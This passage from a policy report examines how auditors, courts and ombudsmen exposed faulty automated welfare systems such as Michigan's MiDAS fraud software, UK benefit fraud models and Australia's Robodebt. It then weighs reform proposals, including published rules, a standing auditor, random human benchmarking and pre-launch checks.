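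Local auditors can also find warning signs. In 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the city's welfare fraud score might be using gender and area of residence as inputs, according to Compact. When a member of parliament asked about algorithms in local government, the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for such inquiries.

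### Michigan's fraud software

In 2011 Michigan's auditors criticised the state's unemployment agency for being too lenient. They estimated that overpayments and undetected fraud had cost $260 million, Pluta (2011) reported in *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, lists these findings among the financial pressures that led the agency to automate. The state had hired a consultancy to help plan the project in about 2010, so the audit can't have started it, but it gave the agency another reason to look harder for fraud.

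The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes software that could not tell a lie from a mistake. When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, it classed her as having deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she also said that she had not meant to mislead anyone.

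The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. She said she had never seen the questionnaire, which the agency had posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. The agency could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

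In a February 2016 report on MiDAS, the auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21% of its other decisions, and that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency generally agreed with the findings and said it had already acted on most of the recommendations. In a second report that April, which looked further into the cause, the auditors found that the system inferred fraud from answers to innocuous questions, such as whether someone had applied because they needed the money, according to Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016). The notices did not give people enough detail to defend themselves, and the agency kept writing to addresses after the post office had returned its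 letters.

Judges had noticed the problem two years earlier in individual cases. In April 2014 one judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system" for a false accusation, and in July another wrote that the software could not read some of the information people had sent in (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). Their rulings did not stop the software from accusing other people. The Detroit Free Press reports that Daniel Di Gregorio, a crane operator, received a new demand for $6,000 weeks after a judge cleared him.

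### How many findings were wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It checked an early batch of 22,427 cases with the US Department of Labor and found that 93% of the findings were wrong (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)). The full results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

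| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on re-examination | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Resolved through appeals at the time | 4,955 | Not part of the review | |

The review therefore reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have caught only about one wrong finding in ten. That share is still far higher than for Robodebt, where one debt in 2,000 reached a tribunal, perhaps because people are less likely to ignore an accusation of fraud that carries a fourfold penalty.

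The results also show that the appeal statistics somewhat overstated the error rate. Judges had declined to uphold 92% of the fraud findings they saw, while the later review reversed 70% of those they never saw. Still, anyone at the agency who had followed the appeals in 2014 would have known that most of the accusations were probably false.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, it had treated an employer's quarterly wage figure as income from weeks in which the person had not worked. The consultancy had recommended spreading earnings this way when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. Robodebt's software did much the same.

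Involving an investigator halved the error rate, but 44% of the findings were still wrong. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the software, so anyone who followed them would also treat a failure to respond as proof of fraud.

The agency's director, not the auditors, stopped the automated accusations in August 2015, after her staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. That November the US Department of Labor formally found that the automated accusations had broken federal rules. A lawsuit against agency officials ended in a settlement that required the state to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. The audit reports did give claimants' lawyers official evidence. Jennifer Lord, who was bringing a separate class action, told the Free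 Press that the April report supported her case.

### British fraud checks

Britain's National Audit Office has examined a machine learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which claimants can ask for before their first payment. Since May 2022 the model has scored these requests and sent the riskiest to an official for review. The office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the model is about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection. Most of the people it flags could still be honest. For example, if 5% of all requests were fraudulent, about 15% of the flagged ones would be.

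Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which works from the auditors' reports, had repeatedly asked the department to publish its tests for unfairness. The department first did so in July 2025. The tests indicated that the model sent too many requests from non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over for review. The department concluded that it was still reasonable to use the model.

The department could test only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, age, because it did not have enough data on the others. The auditors reported this gap but relied on the department's own analysis, so they could not say whether the model treats ethnic groups or disabled people differently. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked for referral rates by protected characteristic. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not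 use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This may be literally correct, since the model refers people to an official for review, but it does not answer the question about unequal treatment.

The auditors also studied a much larger programme in which officials reviewed 1.15 million existing Universal Credit claims. In 2024–25 the officials found a mistake in 20% of the claims they reviewed, compared with 24% in a random sample. The department said the two rates are hard to compare because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p. Even so, four out of five people in the targeted reviews had to answer questions about a correct claim.

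### Late, and mostly about money

Public auditors tend to examine failures after the event. Michigan's constitution, for example, gives the auditor general the job of carrying out "post audits". In Britain, the National Audit Office published its report on the child benefit checks in June 2026, but the tax authority had stopped opening new cases in October 2025. By January it had restored almost three-quarters of the payments (Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*), and in March it relaunched the scheme with the employment check back at the start (Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). The audit was still useful because it explained how the mistake had happened.

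Auditors also examine many other things. In the year that Michigan's auditors reported on MiDAS, they also reported on prison food, road repairs and the state lottery. Australia's audit office, the ANAO, lists the aged-care assessment system as something it could audit. The Ombudsman criticised that system's algorithm in October 2026. The ANAO's description of the possible audit mentions the algorithm but gives more space to $1.5 billion of contracts and the 113,150 people waiting for an assessment, so an audit might not test whether the algorithm assigns people the right level of funding.

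A concern with public money can lead auditors to notice overpayments more readily than underpayments. The British study of benefit fraud left underpayments out, so it would not have covered the cleaner's missing $30 a month. Money can also make a harmful system look successful. According to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, MiDAS helped to increase the agency's holdings from about $3 million to over $69 million in little more than a year. In December 2023 the state's auditors criticised MiDAS again, this time finding that faulty programming had led the agency to undercalculate about half of its fraud penalties and that it might have missed $840 million (Michigan Capitol Confidential). Two state legislative committees questioned the agency's leaders about the report the following April (WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit*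 (2024)).

Auditors consider the law when they check accounts. In Britain, a benefit payment that is higher or lower than the legislation requires counts as irregular. By 2025, successive heads of the National Audit Office had qualified their opinions on the benefits department's accounts for 37 years in a row, and the head did so again in the office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26*. The qualification rests on the department's own estimates of how much it pays wrongly. Parliament learns from it that payments were wrong by billions of pounds, but not which claimants lost out. After nearly four decades, qualifying the accounts is clearly a weak sanction. Auditors seldom ask whether an agency had the legal power to run a system at all, a question that federal officials settled in Michigan.

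An auditor's finding that a system is faulty does not itself reverse any claimant's decision. More than 8,000 eligible British parents lost child benefit payments without warning, but by the end of April 2026 the tax authority had compensated only 51 people, paying £3,200 in total. In Michigan, the agency began refunding $20.8 million after its review. The class action that Lord had started in 2015 led to a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024, almost eight years after the auditors' reports.

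## Proposals for turning single cases into system-wide findings

Tribunals and ombudsmen see a few cases from a faulty system, while the agency that runs it holds the records of everyone affected. Some reform proposals would open the agency's rules and records to outsiders, and others would help reviewers learn more from the cases they already have. Many of these proposals respond to Robodebt. A fair test of each proposal is whether it would have exposed a known failure sooner.

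### Publishing the rules

Recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the Australian government to consider a single legal framework for automation in government services. Departments would give people a clear way to seek review, and explain on their websites that they use automation and how it works. They would also make their algorithms and business rules (the written instructions that programmers turn into code) available to independent experts.

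Experts could then have read the averaging rule in July 2015 and tested it on a casual worker's earnings. Instead, people worked out the method from their own debts. According to Carney, even the lawyers in the two Federal Court challenges, including Peter Hanks, did not know its finer details. Earlier publication might not have ended the scheme, which continued for more than two years after Hanks publicly called averaging unlawful.

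Publishing the business rules might have done more about the automatic cancellations of Australian unemployment payments, because the department didn't know the cancellations were unlawful and had no policy to defend. The rules still required a cancellation after Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the Act in April 2022. A welfare lawyer who compared the rules with the Act could have noticed the mismatch within weeks, but outside lawyers noticed it only in September 2023.

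The main objections to publication come from agencies, which fear that people will use published rules to cheat, and from suppliers, which want to protect their products. The industry association AIIA (2025) opposed a requirement to publish algorithms and instead suggested audits and annual reports on error rates and the number of decisions. Carney rejects any such compromise for welfare. He argues that if no company will sell software on open terms, the government should build its own, even at a higher cost. He accepts that fields such as customs may need more flexible rules.

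Carney's position is convincing for software that calculates a benefit, because its rules are supposed to restate public law and knowing them doesn't help anyone cheat. The position is weaker for fraud scores. A Dutch student who knew that living close to her parents raised her score could register at a friend's address further away. Publishing the formula would also have revealed little about discrimination, since none of its three criteria mentioned origin. For these scores, AIIA's error rates would be more useful than the code if agencies broke them down by group and an independent body checked them.

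Carney notes that the basis of Australia's formula for sorting unemployed people is secret and that, unlike most countries with similar tools, Australia has no data on the formula's accuracy. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 can cover ordinary software and decisions in which a person has the final say, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. But a privacy policy that mentions a program does not let anyone check the program's calculations. The government has also rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, so details of a future scheme that appeared only in Cabinet papers could stay secret.

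### A permanent auditor of automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended (Recommendation 17.2) that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine each system's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The Commission mentioned two candidates, an enhanced national privacy regulator and a new AI safety commissioner.

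Such a body could have drawn a few hundred Robodebts at random in late 2015 and recalculated them from payslips. The department's own 2014 comparison with manual calculations had already exposed the problem, but the department did not have to tell anyone. An outside auditor could have published its findings. The recommendation does not mention lawfulness, so the auditor might have left the legal question to others, but it could still have reported that the debts were wrong.

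Legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng propose a single body that would review individual decisions when people applied, and automatically in high-profile matters, while continuously checking that the software was working as intended. Carney calls this arguably the most effective mechanism suggested so far.

The Australian aged-care algorithm shows the advantage of having one body both review individual cases and investigate the system behind them. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the assessments on which they reached a decision. But HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself. A body with both jobs could have treated the 59% as a reason to test the algorithm.

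The monitors would need a standard, and Sheehy and Ng borrow one from the American law professor Aziz Huq. He argued in 2020 that there is no general case for a right to a human decision, and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, would usually protect them better. If a risk score is calibrated, a quarter of the claims it rates at 25% risk of fraud turn out to be fraudulent.

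A calibrated score can still treat groups unequally. Suppose the invented fraud check flags 300 honest and 100 fraudulent claims in one group, and 900 honest and 300 fraudulent claims in the other. A quarter of the flagged claims are fraudulent in both groups, so the flags are equally reliable. But if each group has 10,000 honest claimants, the check wrongly flags 3% of them in the first group and 9% in the second. When fraud is more common in one group, no imperfect score can make flags equally reliable for both groups and also give them equal rates of false alarms and missed fraud. Huq wanted his right to address discrimination too, so a statute would have to specify which of these measures counts. An individual would also struggle to enforce the right without the monitors' data, because her own file can't show whether a score is calibrated.

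Casework could take time away from monitoring. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A body that had to answer every application might never test software, just as ombudsmen have found that handling complaints takes time away from prevention. A separate budget for monitoring would reduce this risk.

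Governments can also weaken an oversight body by cutting its funding. Australia's Administrative Review Council stopped operating in 2015, the year Robodebt began, and did not return until 2024. Capture is harder to see. Human Services officials helped to write the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt, and Carney describes a culture of "keeping in with government" that left the Ombudsman's strong powers unused. Legislation could make both problems less likely by having Parliament set the oversight body's budget and requiring the body to examine some randomly chosen systems and publish every result. Publishing error rates would help because officials can't negotiate over them as easily as over the wording of a report.

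### Having people decide a random share of cases

An auditor who recalculates decisions needs something reliable to compare them with. The American law professors David Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose that agencies set aside a random share of cases for people to decide, a method they call prospective benchmarking. A gap between the two sets of results can reveal that the software has gone wrong, or that the officials meant to check it have begun to defer to it.

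In Michigan, the unemployment agency's software made about 1,800 fraud findings a month without staff involvement that nobody appealed, and the later review reversed 85% of them. If the agency had given 1% of these cases to staff who contacted the claimant and the employer before deciding, the staff would have handled about 18 cases a month and found about 15 false accusations. The agency would have had strong evidence against its software by the end of 2013, but the automated accusations continued until August 2015.

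The people doing the benchmarking must work from the law and the evidence, not from the program's rules. Michigan's investigators, who could follow the software's logic, still approved many false accusations. Benchmarking would also have missed income apportionment, because Australian officials had used that unlawful method themselves for three decades. When a person and a program reach different decisions, somebody still has to work out which is right.

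Using a lottery to choose who gets a human decision may seem unfair, but the agency could have both the computer and a person decide the sampled cases, and correct any error before it sends the letter. The cost would be limited, since 1% of Australia's 200,000 yearly aged-care assessments would be 2,000 people. Finding the staff may be harder. When Britain's tax authority expanded its child benefit checks, it no longer had experienced people available for the employment check. A permanent sample would at least keep a small team in practice.

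The results also have to reach someone who will act on them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals sampled its decisions at random but used the results mainly to report a high accuracy rate. Human Services launched Robodebt despite its 2014 comparison. Benchmarking is therefore more promising if an outside auditor chooses the sample and publishes the comparison.

### Making more of tribunal cases

The legal scholar Maria O'Sullivan has proposed that tribunals group similar claims and manage them together. A registry might notice ten appeals about the same calculation and put them on one list. The tribunal would then hear a lead case with lawyers on both sides and apply the result to the others. Robodebt cases went to individual tribunal members, who usually ruled against income averaging but sometimes accepted it. A joint hearing would have made it harder for the department to treat this disagreement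 as permission to continue.

The Australian tribunal's new panel and its notices of systemic issues already do part of this, and Carney thinks they go much further than O'Sullivan's idea of a fast track to a more authoritative ruling. Neither approach reaches people who don't apply. By Carney's estimate, only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so even grouping every applicant's case would have left out nearly everyone affected. People with urgent cases would also have to wait for the lead case. An agency could end that case by paying the claimant, as the tax office tried to do with Charmaine McNair, so the tribunal would need the power to continue the case after a refund.

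José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, another scholar whom Carney quotes, would let people challenge the system behind a decision about them, alone or with others it has affected. They could question how the government certified the system before use and monitored it afterwards. Carney worries that arguments about software in ordinary appeals would strain the tribunal and attract vexatious applications. He would rather people took such concerns directly to the auditing body, which could treat a weak complaint as a tip and would not have to hold a hearing.

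In Britain, the Administrative Justice Council has recommended better feedback to the officials who make the first decision. Legal Futures reports that claimants and their representatives would use feedback tools to tell officials what a wrong decision had cost them and other public services. This feedback could help expose systemic failures if tribunals added a short code to each ruling showing which figure they had changed and why. Fifty rulings coded for an omitted earnings allowance would lead the housing agency to the missing $100 step, whereas 50 separate accounts of hardship might not.

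Tribunals may object that they have no time, since they had 745,000 open cases in early 2025, 14% more than a year earlier. Choosing a code would take a judge seconds, but acting on it could be expensive for the agency. According to Carney, the British government refused to change how Universal Credit handles irregular earnings, even after adverse findings, and successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

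The Council also wants a public services ombudsman for England, to simplify the current schemes. If the health service passed faulty data to local councils, complaints about both could then go to the same office. A merger would not by itself let the new ombudsman investigate without a complaint. The Northern Irish office has this power, which would probably matter more than the merger. Many of the largest systems, including Universal Credit and child benefit, cover more than England, so Parliament would have to decide whether the new office could examine them.

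### Checks before launch

It is best to find flaws before the software affects anyone. Carney thinks public hearings held by an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably protect people well enough. He says no government has seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay.

Carney also doubts that governments will test a scheme in public when its purpose is to save money. Robodebt was projected to save $4 billion or more, and governments do not publicise such measures before announcing the budget. The incentive to seek these savings comes from the way departments work. Jacob Priergaard, whom Carney cites, points out that the department delivering welfare payments could not change welfare policy, so it could find savings only by running its services more cheaply or by pursuing overpayments.

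The aged-care algorithm followed a similar course. The government decided to remove assessors' power to override it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, well over a year before the change took effect in November 2025. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted care providers and consumer advocates about removing the override. (The department had tested the tool's questions, but with earlier versions.)

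Carney's doubt does not hold everywhere. Britain's tax authority piloted its child benefit checks, which were also meant to save money, and Human Services piloted Robodebt. Neither pilot protected the public, because the tax authority moved the check that had made its pilot work, and Human Services went ahead although most people in its pilot had not responded. A pilot is useful only if somebody outside the agency can stop the expansion when the results are bad or the process changes. Carney suggests launching large schemes as trials that users can help to redesign. The finance department would then have to accept that the savings might shrink.

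Courts could enforce some of these checks by reviewing agencies' impact assessments. The EU's AI Act will require such assessments, and the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* is a private member's proposal to do the same in Britain. American judges have reviewed environmental impact statements for more than 50 years, asking whether the agency properly considered the harm, not whether the project is wise. This kind of review suits judges because they would not have to calculate error rates themselves. A judge reviewing an assessment of Robodebt could have asked why it left out the 2014 comparison.

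However, a court can review an assessment only if someone knows about it and can afford to sue, and by then the minister has usually announced the scheme. Agencies may also write long, defensive assessments to survive a lawsuit. Carney notes serious reservations among scholars about whether such assessments lead to any remedy. In its assessment, the British tax authority predicted little trouble for honest parents. Press reports brought the first round of checks to an end within about three months, which was likely faster than a court would have stopped it.

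Australia has one check at the drafting stage. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, states that a system needs express legal authority if it makes decisions under legislation. This should prompt departments to ask whether a system has that authority when they draft a bill. But the Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet with a statement that it needed no legislation, so nobody would have consulted the guidance.

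### Australia's planned framework

More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia has neither a general law on automated decisions nor a body to audit them. The Commission recommended only that the government "consider" these two reforms, and in 2023 the government agreed to consider the legal framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises the public consultation that followed. Carney criticises the consultation paper for ignoring how anyone would monitor or enforce the new rules.

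The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which ministers announced on 20 July 2026, includes a plan for the Attorney-General to develop a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement gives no date for the framework and mentions neither legislation nor an auditing body. Shepparton News reported that the industry minister spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. A code without legal force would fall short of the framework the Royal Commission had in mind.

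| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission recommends considering a legal framework and an auditing body |
| November 2023 | The government agrees to consider a framework |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | The Attorney-General's Department consults the public |
| August 2025 | The department publishes a summary of the consultation |
| 20 July 2026 | Ministers announce that the Attorney-General will develop a framework |
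| 20 August 2026 | A parliamentary committee on AI begins its term |
| 7 September 2026 | An independent member of parliament introduces her own bill |

The committee can examine the risks and opportunities of AI in general, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so it will have to divide its attention between automated government decisions and many other subjects.

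Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would set one standard for the whole government, with human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the bill on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, lists a public register of systems, a general ban on automating discretionary judgements, and review and audit functions for the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

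Giving audits to an existing office would be quicker than building a new one. But the Ombudsman already handles thousands of complaints a year and did not test the aged-care algorithm, so it would need statisticians and dedicated funding for audits. The ban on automating discretion would have covered the unlawful benefit cancellations, but only if someone had noticed that the law now required discretion. A public register that included the business rules would have made someone more likely to notice.

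The bill's chances look poor. In late November 2026, OPAX had recorded no progress since the day Chaney introduced it, and four of her five other bills had dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

Agencies are acting before the framework is in place. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that some of the most severe automated penalties for unemployed people would resume the following week, more than two years after it began suspending them. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department promised the necessary software changes and better training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Without published rules or an outside auditor, they cannot check whether the problems have been fixed.
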